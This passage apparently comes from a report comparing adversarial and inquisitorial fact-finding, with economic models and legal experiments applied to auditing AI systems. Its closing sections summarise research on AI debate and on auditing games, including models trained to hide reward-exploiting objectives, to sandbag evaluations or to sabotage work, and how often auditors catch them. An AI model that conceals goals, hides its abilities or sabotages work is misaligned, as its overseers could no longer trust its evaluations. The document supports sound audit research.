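Suppose instead that a single investigator receives $50,000 for a decision in either direction. Searching one side gives a 40% chance of the prize. Searching both raises it only to 48%, because 16% of the time the investigator finds evidence on both sides and the two pieces cancel out. The second search therefore adds 8 percentage points, worth $4,000, but costs $12,000, so the investigator will skip it unless the prize rises to $12,000 / 0.08 = $150,000.

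| | Two advocates | One investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prize | $50,000 for a decision in the advocate's favor | $150,000 for a decision in either direction |
| Chance of earning it | 24% each | 48% |
| Expected total payment | $24,000 | $72,000 |
| Total cost of the searches | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The investigator costs three times as much for the same work. If each search had a 50% chance of success, a second search would not raise the chance of a prize, so no payment tied to the decision could make the investigator do both.

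These figures assume that the investigator commits to both searches in advance and reports all the evidence found. An investigator who could hide evidence would be tempted to, since showing one piece earns $150,000 and showing both earns nothing. The regulator could remove the temptation by also paying $150,000 when the rules stay the same, but the investigator could then collect the money without searching.

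This argument is weaker when someone can check the work and reward accuracy directly, as in Gujarat, but it may not disappear. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) allowed contracts to reward the information itself and still found that partisans cost less than impartial agents. The argument also requires a decision-maker who can commit to paying by outcome, and few regulators of AI pay anyone this way. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that Dewatripont and Tirole assume this commitment.

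Beniers and colleagues also found that advocates become more expensive when the search has two rounds. If the advocate for tightening finds something in the first round, the opponent can at best keep the rules as they are, and will stop searching unless paid for that outcome. But an advocate can earn that payment by doing nothing. Suppose an unsuccessful first search lowers the chance of success in the second from 40% to one third. Each advocate must then be paid $36,000 when the rules stay the same and $72,000 for a win, and on average makes $16,800 more than the effort costs.

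The proposed remedy is to have the advocates search in turn. The second advocate's prize can then depend on what the first one found, which removes the surplus if each side searches for a single round. However, searching in turn makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

### What silence reveals

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who interprets the reports of two opposed parties. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even though the arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were. Shin attributed the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

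A simpler example than Shin's shows how this can happen. In it, a system has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. An arbitrator working alone has a 60% chance of learning whether the flaw exists and otherwise guesses, so is right 80% of the time.

Now suppose the developer has a 90% chance of knowing the truth and the challenger has a 30% chance, which also averages 60%. The developer produces proof if it knows the system is sound, and the challenger produces proof if it knows of a flaw. If neither produces proof, the arbitrator should conclude that there is a flaw, because the developer of a sound system would very probably have proved it sound. The arbitrator is then right every time there is a flaw and 90% of the time when there is none, or 95% overall.

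If both parties had a 60% chance, the arbitrator would be right 80% of the time, no better than alone. In this example the gain comes entirely from one party knowing more than the other and the arbitrator knowing which one. The gain also depends on the developer being able to prove the system sound. Developers can rarely prove that a system has no serious flaws, though they can often prove that it passed a particular test.

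Interested parties may also investigate when a neutral decision-maker would not. *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim, 2015) compares experts hired by the parties with experts appointed by the judge. Suppose a case could go either way, each party has $100,000 at stake, and a correct decision is worth $100,000 to the court. An expert costs $30,000, has an 80% chance of finding evidence, and is right 80% of the time when they find it.

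Kim found a range of costs in which a party to a lawsuit would hire an expert but the court would not. To illustrate, suppose a correct decision is worth $100,000 to the court and winning is worth $100,000 to the plaintiff. If one expert would raise the court's chance of deciding correctly from 50% to 74%, the expert is worth $24,000 to the court. If a plaintiff who would lose without evidence has a 40% chance of winning with an expert, the expert is worth $40,000 to the plaintiff. At any fee between those amounts, the plaintiff hires an expert and the court does not. But given the same amount of expert advice, the judge decides more accurately with court-appointed experts, because the parties hide whatever hurts them.

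### Extremes and averages

Hiding evidence can be very effective when a party has many experts or test results to choose from. Kim cites a description of how US litigants can consult a dozen experts informally, retain the five most promising and call only the most favorable as a witness.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared opposed parties with a neutral investigator as a problem in statistics. In the model, each party reports only its most favorable evidence, and the court bases its estimate on the two extremes. A neutral investigator instead reports the average of all the evidence. The parties have better information, but the investigator has no bias, and Kobayashi and Froeb found that neither system is always more accurate.

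Suppose ten tests each give a noisy measurement of how often a system makes mistakes. The developer reports the lowest result, the challenger reports the highest, and the judge takes the point halfway between them, called the midrange. A neutral investigator reports the mean of all ten. If the measurement errors are symmetrical, both estimators are right on average, so the better one is the one that varies less from sample to sample.

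Start with results that are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width 1, known as a uniform distribution. For n results, the variances are

midrange: 1 / [2(n + 1)(n + 2)] = 1/264, or about 0.0038, for n = 10

mean: 1 / (12n) = 1/120, or about 0.0083, for n = 10

The midrange has less than half the variance of the mean, even though it uses only the lowest and highest of the ten results. A uniform distribution has fixed limits, and those two results tend to fall close to them, so their midpoint is a good estimate of the center.

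A normal distribution, or bell curve, has no upper or lower limit. Most results fall near the center, and the extremes vary widely between samples. According to standard tables, the midrange of ten results has about 0.186 times the variance of a single result, while the mean has 0.1 times.

| Variance with ten results | Midrange of two partisan reports | Mean from a neutral investigator |
| --- | --- | --- |
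| Uniform distribution, width 1 | 0.0038 | 0.0083 |
| Normal distribution with the same spread | 0.0155 | 0.0083 |

The neutral investigator is now more accurate by almost the same factor. The better procedure therefore depends on how the evidence is distributed, which a court or regulator may not know.

The midrange also works only if both sides search equally hard. If the developer picks the lowest of ten uniform results and the challenger picks the highest of only two, they report 0.09 and 0.67 on average. The midpoint is then 0.38 instead of the true center of 0.5, which makes the system look more reliable than it is. A judge could correct for this only if they knew how many results each side had to choose from.

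A regulator should prefer the mean for estimating a system's typical error rate when errors follow a bell curve, but needs the worst result to learn whether the system ever fails catastrophically. An average can hide that result, and a challenger has a strong incentive to report it.

*Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models parties who can also choose between interpretations of the same evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings the party more if it does. The resulting decisions favor the party whose interpretation is less likely and more extreme. This bias disappears as evidence accumulates, or as the court gets better at telling which interpretation fits.

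### Exaggeration and cross-examination

In the models so far, the parties could hide or select evidence but not distort it. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) allows distortion at a cost. The plaintiff and the defendant both know the true damages, while the court knows only what damages are on average. Testifying has a fixed cost, and distorting the evidence adds half the square of the distortion, so large distortions cost far more than small ones.

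Suppose the court expects damages of 10, and testifying costs a party 2 in the same units. If the true figure is 11, neither party testifies and the court awards 10. If the true figure is 15, the plaintiff testifies and claims about 15.98. The court expects this much exaggeration and awards 15. The plaintiff spends money on exaggerating and deceives no one, but an honest claim of 15 would have led the court to award less.

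Under the inquisitorial procedure in this model, the judge decides in advance whether to hear nobody, one party or both. This works better than the adversarial procedure, which leaves the choice to the parties, when accuracy matters either very little or a great deal. In the first case the judge can save everyone the expense by hearing nobody, and in the second the judge can summon a party even when both would have stayed silent. Between these extremes the adversarial procedure can be better, since the parties come forward only when the truth is far from what the court expects. Accuracy presumably matters a great deal for an AI system that could do grave harm, so the model supports giving someone the power to compel testimony. Emons and Fluet suggest that a judge who could either summon the parties or leave the choice to them would have the advantages of both procedures.

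Cross-examination seems like an obvious defense against hidden evidence, since an opponent can press the witness on what they left out. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, show how it can make decisions worse. In their model, the plaintiff may present a favorable but inconclusive piece of evidence while hiding a conclusive one that favors the defendant. The defendant's lawyer chooses questions to make the witness look deceitful, whether or not the witness is. Their worked example gives these figures:

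| | No cross-examination | Cross-examination, no reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plaintiff's chance of uncovering the evidence | 86% | 79% |
| Defendant's chance of uncovering the evidence | 50% | 31% |
| Honest plaintiff with inconclusive evidence fails questioning | n/a | 44% |
| Plaintiff hiding evidence fails questioning | n/a | 85% |

Under these figures and their formulas, the court decides correctly about 77% of the time without cross-examination and 74% with it. The questioning itself does no net harm. The lawyer makes the questions as aggressive as the court will tolerate, and at that limit a witness who fails is equally likely to be in the right or in the wrong, so ruling against that witness corrects as many mistakes as it creates.

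The harm arises because both sides search less for evidence. The plaintiff has less to gain from finding evidence that a lawyer can discredit, and the defendant can attack the plaintiff's evidence instead of looking for its own. The same could happen in AI safety testing. If a challenger can make any safety test look dishonest, a developer has less reason to run tests, and the challenger has less reason to run its own.

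Fluet and Lanzi's safeguard is to let the witness's own lawyer ask further questions after cross-examination to repair the damage. For a given amount of evidence, decisions are then more accurate than with no questioning at all. But the plaintiff still has less incentive to search for evidence than without cross-examination, so the overall effect could be positive or negative. A scheme that lets challengers attack a developer's tests should at least let the developer respond.

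### A developer facing a challenger

Some of these assumptions fit AI disputes fairly well. A developer and an injured user usually want opposite findings, although a settlement can give both a reason to keep quiet. Much of the evidence is hard to fake, because a neutral person can often rerun the input that made a system fail. Failures are easier to reproduce in conventional software than in a model that may answer the same question differently each time.

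The assumption of a capable decision-maker is less likely to hold. A lawsuit has a judge, but when a company releases a model, there may be nobody whose job is to hear both sides and decide. Customers and journalists can be skeptical, but they rarely know which tests the company ran, so they can't tell which results are missing.

The assumption that fails most badly is that both sides can obtain evidence. Milgrom and Roberts need someone who wants the truth known and also knows it. With AI systems, the people with the most motive usually have the least access. In the advocates example, suppose that limited access cuts the challenger's chance of finding evidence from 40% to 4%, while the developer's stays at 40%. The prize needed to make the challenger search rises tenfold:

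$12,000 / (0.04 × 0.6) = $500,000

Even when the prize is large enough to make the challenger search for evidence, the challenger finds it only 4% of the time, because a larger prize doesn't improve the odds. If the chance of finding evidence is zero, as it is for an outsider who wants to test an unreleased model, no prize can make the search worthwhile.

Unequal access can also change how much evidence the developer produces. *Information Gatekeepers* (Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey) models two adversaries who pay for public information to sway a decision-maker. When information becomes more expensive for one adversary, that adversary collects less and the other collects more. A developer whose critics face high costs may therefore produce more evidence of its own, and the record would then favor the developer even more.

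Within the models, one way to correct this is to give challengers access, which raises their chance of finding something. Another is to treat the developer's silence as evidence against it, as the arbitrator did in the simplified version of Shin's argument. This second approach requires no access to the system, but someone outside the company has to know what evidence the developer could have produced.

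## Experiments comparing adversarial and inquisitorial fact-finding

The economic models predict how people with opposed interests will search for evidence and report it. Psychologists and economists have tested some of these predictions by having volunteers, many of them students, act as lawyers, litigants and judges in invented cases.

### Searching harder when the facts are bad

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) came close to isolating the effect of motive. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a criminal case. A man had knocked his friend to the floor of a tavern and thrown something at him, and the friend had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The question was whether the stabbing was justified self-defense.

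Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case, using points that they believed were worth money. Each further fact cost more than the one before. Half the students were partisans, who represented one of the two men and expected their pay to depend partly on the verdict. The others had instructions to help the judge decide fairly and had no stake in the outcome. The researchers also fixed how many of the facts favored a student's side, at 25%, 50% or 75%. (Neutral students had no side, so the researchers assigned them one for the purpose of counting.)

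| Share of facts favoring the student's side | Facts bought by partisans | Facts bought by neutral students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, partisans bought an average of 21.7 facts and neutral students 22.0, so having a stake made people work harder only when they were losing. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutral students stopped once they felt sure what had happened, whereas partisans with a bad case kept buying because they still needed facts that could win it.

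If people behave this way with AI systems, a challenger is most useful when the early evidence looks good for the developer, because a neutral examiner might be satisfied and stop. The same motive would lead a developer with good early results to stop testing. The bottom row of the table fits that idea, but the difference could be due to chance.

The students all bought facts from the same stock at the same prices, unlike developers and outside challengers. The experiment also ended before any verdict, so it measured effort and reporting but not whether anyone reached the right answer.

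### What reached the judge

After searching, each student chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Neutral students passed on almost exactly the mix they had found, while partisans left out nearly everything that hurt their side. The researchers then paired the students and calculated what a judge would have received from each pair. This table shows the share of those facts that favored one lawyer, the partisan in mixed pairs.

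| Share among the facts found | Two neutral lawyers | One partisan, one neutral | Two partisans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | about 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | 88% | 64% |

When the facts were balanced, the two partisans' omissions canceled out. When the facts were lopsided, two partisans made the weaker case look better than it was, and the numbers of facts they bought explain why. Against another partisan, the lawyer with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average. A quarter of them were favorable, or about 6.9. The lawyer with the stronger case bought 17.0, of which three quarters, or about 12.8, were favorable. If each passed on only the favorable ones, the weaker side's share would be

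6.9 / (6.9 + 12.8) = 35%

which is very close to the 36% observed. Had both searched equally hard, the share would have been 25%. The distortion came almost entirely from the extra effort of the losing side. It also runs in the direction that the model by Froeb and colleagues predicts.

This is an advantage if the first facts to turn up are unrepresentative, because two partisans partly correct an error that two neutral lawyers would pass on to the judge. It is a defect if the facts are lopsided because one side really is wrong, since the partisans then make a bad case look better. A challenger who works very hard against a sound AI system could likewise make a weak objection look better than it is.

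Pairs with one partisan and one neutral member always favored the partisan, by 8 to 13 percentage points. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a neutral auditor while the developer argues its own case, because the auditor reports good and bad results alike, the developer publicizes the good ones, and nobody has a motive to add more bad ones.

In this experiment, a judge would have received between 18 and 20 different facts from each kind of pair, with no reliable difference between them. This result does not support the claim, often made by supporters of adversarial procedure, that it brings out more facts.

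### Whether the questioner knows where to look

In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, which first appeared in 2000, Block, Parker and colleagues studied what happens when someone is hiding a decisive fact, which nobody was doing in the 1973 experiment. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*. One party, "Mr. Wrong", deserved to lose to his opponent, "Mr. Right", and held information that would discredit his own case. The adversarial referee stayed passive until the decision, while the inquisitorial referee controlled the inquiry and heard the parties only as witnesses.

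The researchers also varied what Mr. Right knew. With *private* information, only Mr. Wrong knew anything about the discrediting fact. With *correlated* information, Mr. Right had a clue to what it was.

Suppose a vendor knows that its benefits software ignores the code for diabetes. To a claimant who has only a letter stating her weekly hours of care, this is private information, since nothing in the letter points to the fault. A second claimant has noticed that her diabetic neighbors all receive fewer hours than other people with similar needs. She has never heard of the code, but she knows what to ask about, so her information is correlated with the vendor's.

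The inquisitorial procedure revealed more hidden facts and produced more accurate decisions when information was private, but the adversarial procedure did better on both measures when information was correlated.

A likely explanation is that the inquisitorial referee has more control over the questioning, while Mr. Right sometimes has a better idea of what to ask. Suppose the hidden fact concerns one of 20 topics and there is time for ten questions, each covering one topic. An inquisitorial referee can ask all ten and has a 50% chance of finding the fact. Under the adversarial procedure, each party asks five, and Mr. Wrong uses his to ask about something harmless. Mr. Right's chance of finding the fact is then 5 in 20 without a clue, but 5 in 6 if a clue narrows the search to six topics.

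| | Referee asks ten questions | Mr. Right asks five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private information | 50% | 25% |
| Correlated information | 50% | 83% |

These numbers are invented, and they apply only if the referee never hears about the clue. If the referee began by asking Mr. Right what he suspected, the referee could cover all six topics and would be certain to find the fact. So the adversarial procedure's advantage may depend on the clue getting lost when the person who has it can't ask the questions.

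### When the fact stays hidden

Sometimes neither procedure uncovered the decisive fact and the referee had to decide without it. Block and Parker (2004) examined these cases using part of the same data in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*. In Shin's model, an arbitrator holds silence against the party who probably knows the truth, which makes the adversarial procedure more accurate when one party is better informed. Block and Parker instead found that inquisitorial referees decided more accurately when the fact stayed hidden.

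*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), an earlier version of the work, reports that the referees did not reason as Shin's model assumes. Adversarial referees were also more likely than inquisitorial ones to divide the money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory predicts. One party in this experiment always deserved to lose, so an equal split always gave half the money to the wrong party.

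This weakens the case for relying on a decision-maker's skepticism when challengers have no access. A regulator who wants a developer's silence to count against the developer should probably say so in advance, for example by publishing a list of required tests and treating any missing result as a failure. People left to draw that inference themselves may settle on a middle estimate instead.

### Spending, settlement and care

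Guerra and colleagues tested what each procedure costs and whether it makes people more careful. Their 234 subjects, students in Lausanne, played a game about medical malpractice. The doctor could pay to be careful, which cut the chance of harming the patient from 50% to 10%. If harm occurred, the patient sued for 100 units of the game's currency. In one version, the doctor and patient could settle before trial.

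At trial, the doctor and the patient each chose how much to spend. The party in the right, meaning a careful doctor or the patient of a careless one, had a head start, and the bigger spender after that adjustment won. The head start was 20 units under the adversarial procedure and 70 under the inquisitorial one, because an inquisitorial judge does more of the fact-finding.

| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
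| --- | --- | --- |
| Average spending per person, no settlement stage | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Average spending per person, after settlement failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Share of cases settled | 51.0% | 43.5% |

Under the adversarial procedure, the two sides together spent about 106 units competing for 100, and about 149 after a failed settlement. Theory predicted a combined 80 units in either case. Spending may have been higher after failed settlements because the participants were angry, or because the toughest bargainers were the ones who went to trial.

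Doctors were also more careful under the inquisitorial procedure, though the effect was not always statistically significant. Careful doctors could expect more help from the judge if something went wrong, which gave doctors more reason to take care.

Careful doctors also won more often under the inquisitorial procedure, but this is weak evidence of which procedure is better at finding the truth, because the researchers made the inquisitorial procedure more accurate by design when they gave the party in the right a head start of 70 units instead of 20. A real official investigating an AI system might give that head start to the wrong side, especially if the developer supplies most of the evidence.

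The results on spending and settlement are more useful for understanding challenges to AI systems. A challenger with little money may be unable to stay in an expensive contest, even if the facts support their case. Settling is cheaper, but it may keep the system's flaw secret.

### How fair and accurate each procedure looks

People may also judge a procedure by whether it lets them be heard. In *Redesigning the Science Court*, Sevier (2014) had 241 Americans read about a patient who blamed a company's blood pressure drug for stomach bleeding. Half read that each side would choose, pay and cross-examine expert witnesses. The rest read that the court would appoint one expert, whom neither side could cross-examine. Both groups then rated the procedure they had read about on seven-point scales.

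The inquisitorial version scored higher for accuracy (5.14 against 4.4), but the adversarial version scored higher for legitimacy (4.7 against 4.3), based on questions about qualities such as voice, dignity and control. In two smaller studies in the same article, of 142 and 55 people, participants thought the adversarial version was more legitimate than accurate and the inquisitorial version more accurate than legitimate. This held for both the drug lawsuit and a criminal case about a dog bite.

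These ratings are opinions about a written description, and nobody checked them against a correct verdict. They may also change once people know who won. Sevier (2014) found in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* that views of the adversarial system depended heavily on the outcome of the dispute, while views of the inquisitorial system did not. An affected party who loses an adversarial hearing might therefore think much less of it than these ratings suggest.

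### What taking a side does to evidence

Partisans may distort evidence without meaning to. In *Adversary Social Roles* (1983), Vidmar and Laird showed people the same fight and then called them to testify for one of the two sides or for the court. Listeners who did not know which side had called a witness still judged the testimony to favor that side. The witnesses gained nothing by slanting their accounts.

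Trained experts can also favor the side that hires them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. They led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defense had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The gap was wider on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires considerable judgment, than on a tool that relies mostly on the offender's record.

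Lawyers normally choose experts who already agree with them, so in real trials it is hard to tell how much being hired by one side affects an expert's opinion. In this experiment, the researchers assigned the experts to sides, which rules out prior agreement as the explanation for their differences. Because the experiment compared the two sides only with each other, it doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

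Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes a related experiment on a simulated child sexual abuse case. The researchers varied which side hired the expert and how suggestive the police interview of the child was. As the title indicates, experts may be more likely to favor the side paying them when the evidence is poor. For AI systems, that would make an expert's opinion about whether a model is "deceptive" easier to sway than a count of how often it gave a wrong dose.

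The law students in the 1973 experiment showed something similar. Contrary to what one might expect, partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more evidence against their own side than those who faced a neutral lawyer. Lind and colleagues suspected that the students had misread damaging facts as helpful ones. The more students overestimated how much of the evidence favored them, the more damaging facts they tended to pass on (a correlation of 0.60). A review article, *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), argues that the effect is general, and that playing an adversarial role shifts people's interpretations, beliefs and judgments toward that role.

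The usual reply is that two opposed biases are safer than one hidden bias, because each side can expose or offset the other's. Experiments give this some support. In the 1973 experiment, balanced pairs of partisan lawyers gave the judge a balanced record, even though each lawyer's own report was badly skewed. Guerra and colleagues cite two other experiments. In Thibaut and colleagues (1972), decision-makers relied less on their initial prejudices when two people presented the facts than when one did. In Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), competition between two experts led them to tell the truth and improved the decisions of the people they advised.

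The reply works only if both sides can take part on similar terms. The mixed pairs in 1973 each had one partisan and no opposing partisan, and their bias went uncorrected. An AI developer is in much the same position when its staff sincerely believe in its product and the challenger can't see the system.

### Language models arguing before a judge

AI safety researchers have run similar contests with language models. In a *debate*, two debaters defend different answers to a question before a less knowledgeable judge. Researchers compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They hope debate will help people supervise models more knowledgeable than themselves, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors.

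*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, using human debaters. Judges answered questions about a long story they could not read, although debaters could show them verified quotations. They chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the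 debaters had a text the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

All of these experiments handicapped the single adviser by telling it to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right only half the time. Real auditors do not decide at random whether to mislead people. Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, and judges were still convinced of a wrong answer less often in a debate than in a consultancy.

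In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied public controversies instead of stories. People with mainstream or skeptical views judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to two opposed AI advisers (debate) or to one (consultancy). Debate improved their accuracy by up to about 10 percentage points over consultancy. Debate helped people with mainstream views most, but some skeptics who had started out wrong also moved toward the right answer.

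This is good evidence that hearing two sides can help a poorly informed judge, but much weaker evidence about the motives of the people arguing. The researchers assigned the positions and varied how many sides the judge heard, and the debaters had nothing to lose if someone found a flaw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) came closer to varying motive. Judges decided more accurately when the researchers had trained the debaters to win, but training a single adviser to persuade brought no such improvement.

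Debaters in these experiments also usually have equal access to the evidence. Both have read the story, so if one misrepresents it, the other can quote the passage that proves it. An outside challenger who disputes a developer's claim about an unreleased model has no comparable evidence to cite.

### Clues about AI systems

Block and colleagues' distinction between private and correlated information helps explain when a challenger is likely to do better than a neutral investigator. Information about a flaw is private when the challenger has no independent sign of it. Such a challenger can send a chatbot thousands of questions but has no particular reason to ask about one subject over another. The experiment suggests that a neutral investigator who controls the inquiry would do better here.

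A challenger who has access to the system or a record of harm is closer to the correlated case. Ethel Jacobs's lawyers knew what care she needed and how many hours the algorithm had cut, so they could ask the state specific questions. Hugging Face had a similar clue from the break-in on its servers.

One person's bad experience is often a poor clue. Imagine that a fair hiring system would reject 40% of applicants from some group and a biased one would reject 60%, and that one system in ten is biased. An applicant from the group who is rejected should raise her estimate that the system is biased from 10% to only 14%, because fair systems reject plenty of people too. Now suppose a union has records for 100 comparable applicants from the group, of whom 60 were rejected. Each rejection multiplies the odds of bias by 1.5 and each acceptance divides them by 1.5, so the records multiply the odds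 by

1.5^60 / 1.5^40 = 1.5^20, or about 3,300

This raises the probability of bias to more than 99%. The calculation assumes that the applicants' results are independent and that nothing else explains the gap. A real union would have to check both assumptions. But the calculation shows why an organisation that collects complaints can be a much better challenger than any single complainant.

The evidence that parties present can also be false. In *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 moderators and users of Discord, a chat platform, about how its communities handle reports of harassment. They warn that users who control the evidence can forge a conversation by copying someone else's name and picture. The law students in the 1973 experiment, by contrast, bought genuine facts and could only choose which to leave out. A person who reports an AI system's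 harmful answer can invent that answer, so whoever receives the report needs the system's logs or some other way to confirm it.

A neutral investigator could use many of these clues too, if affected parties had a way to pass them on before the audit's scope was set. HireVue's auditors, for example, could have asked rejected applicants what went wrong in their interviews. The challenger's remaining advantage would be a willingness to keep investigating when early evidence favors the developer.

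## What each level of access lets a tester find

The law students in the 1973 experiment all bought facts from the same stock, which let the researchers compare motives. Measuring the effect of access requires testers who have the same motive but see different amounts of the system. Several recent experiments come close to this design. In most, researchers plant a flaw in a model, give people or AI agents different tools, and see who finds it.

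### The levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels. Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the values it computes while processing an input). It also lets the tester train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, source code and documents.

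| What the tester gets | A flaw it can expose |
| --- | --- |
| Outputs | The system approves one group less often than another |
| Scores or word probabilities | The developer has swapped the system's real answer for another |
| Activations | A reply that reads as honest is a lie |
| Weights, with fine-tuning | The model hides an ability during tests |
| Training data, code and documents | A coding error or a skewed dataset causes the failures |

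The access in the last row doesn't include the access in the others. A lawyer with a vendor's source code may have no way to run the system, and a customer can run it without seeing any documents.

Some affected parties have less than black-box access, because they can't submit test cases and must rely on records of past decisions. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated such audits on two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage. The auditor only had to estimate differences between groups, one of the simplest audit tasks, but common privacy protections, such as trimming or anonymizing individual records, could still greatly increase the error.

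### The 2024 dispute

Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests miss too much. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. If a model fails dangerously on one input in 100,000, someone who tries 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. With white-box access, a tester can calculate which changes to an input push the model toward failing.

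Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that every auditor should have at least black-box access. It shows what the system did, exposes no source code, and lets the auditor repeat the same test after the developer changes the model. They proposed treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with an assumption about the system and rejects it only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true.

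Suppose the presumption is that a hiring system treats two groups alike. A tester submits 200 comparable applications from each group, and the system accepts 50% of one and 40% of the other. If the presumption were true, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time, so a tester using the usual 5% threshold would reject the presumption. With 50 applications per group, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time.

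Cen and Alur compare the presumption to the burden of proof in law. With only 50 applications per group, neither a challenger trying to prove the system unfair nor a developer trying to prove it fair could succeed, so whichever side bears the burden loses.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more access. The most important factor is whether the tester knows what to measure. With enough queries, a tester can find a gap between groups because it is an average over ordinary cases, but a rare failure that nobody has thought of is much harder to find this way.

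### Searching for planted flaws

The best-known experiment on access is in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its training scored answers, and to conceal that goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team restricted to black-box access failed. This fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but only one team had black-box access, and it may have been less skilled or less lucky. The result also doesn't show how much the weights helped and how much the training data did.

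People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data analysis and tools for reading the model's internals found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Reading the internals and searching the training data were both key to finding the goal. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so these success rates may overstate its ability.

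AuditBench's results were less favorable to white-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation. With ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It had the model continue raw text instead of answering as a chatbot, and a second AI model wrote many varied openings. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat, and in two thirds of those attempts it never used the tool.

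White-box tools helped with some models and hurt with others. On the models that the researchers had trained hardest not to confess, these tools lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points on average. Some tools produced false leads, and the agent followed them instead of asking useful questions. AuditBench did not include a tool for searching the training data, which may partly explain why deep access looked more valuable in the 2025 game.

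The text-continuation tool counts as black-box because it uses only inputs and outputs. But an ordinary chat window doesn't offer it, so an outsider who has only the public product is closer to the 35.5% than to the 58%.

### When more access produces false alarms

A tester can also use extra access to falsely accuse a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested for *sandbagging*, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three harmless ones, and gave some of them odd habits to confuse the other team.

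The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three harmless models as sandbaggers. After up to 80 more hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

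Fine-tuning was still valuable because training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out the sandbagging models' full abilities. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Flaws that a model doesn't try to hide are easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human researcher used its reports and transcripts to identify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one saboteur, because clear evidence against the other two got lost among the transcripts. The researcher found that evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The researcher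 didn't need access to the models' internals, but it probably helped to have done the same job in Anthropic's real audits.

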